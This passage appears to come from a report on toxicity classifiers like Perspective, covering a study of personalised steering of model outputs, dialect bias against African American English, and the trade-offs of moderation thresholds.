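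Coroi measured the difference between Perspective's scores for the new text and its scores for a response the user had accepted. The three main versions reduced this difference by 15% to 21%, though it was already very small. The largest reduction was from 0.0107 to 0.0085 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold version affected only about 13% of prompts but reduced the difference on those by 34%. Generation took about twice as long.

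The steering was only modestly personal. The pattern of reductions across categories had a median similarity of 0.845 to the user's own weights and 0.765 to those of a randomly chosen other user, where 1 is a perfect match. The ratings came from a study of helpfulness, so they are a poor guide to what offends people. No users judged the steered text. Steering could also remove content along with hostility. When asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model mentioned wars and terrorism, while the steered model emphasised compassion and tolerance. This lowered the identity-attack score from 0.28 to 0.06 but made the answer less complete.

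Looser thresholds also let through more real abuse. If a website relaxed its threshold only for text that looks like AAE, people could get an insult past the classifier by adding markers of the dialect. Some abuse already scores too low. One of Sap and colleagues' classifiers missed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in White-aligned English, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed hate that readers can recognise only with background knowledge, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. A stricter threshold would catch more veiled hate but also flag more harmless AAE. No threshold could allow a harmless greeting that scored 0.90 and block a veiled threat that scored 0.30.
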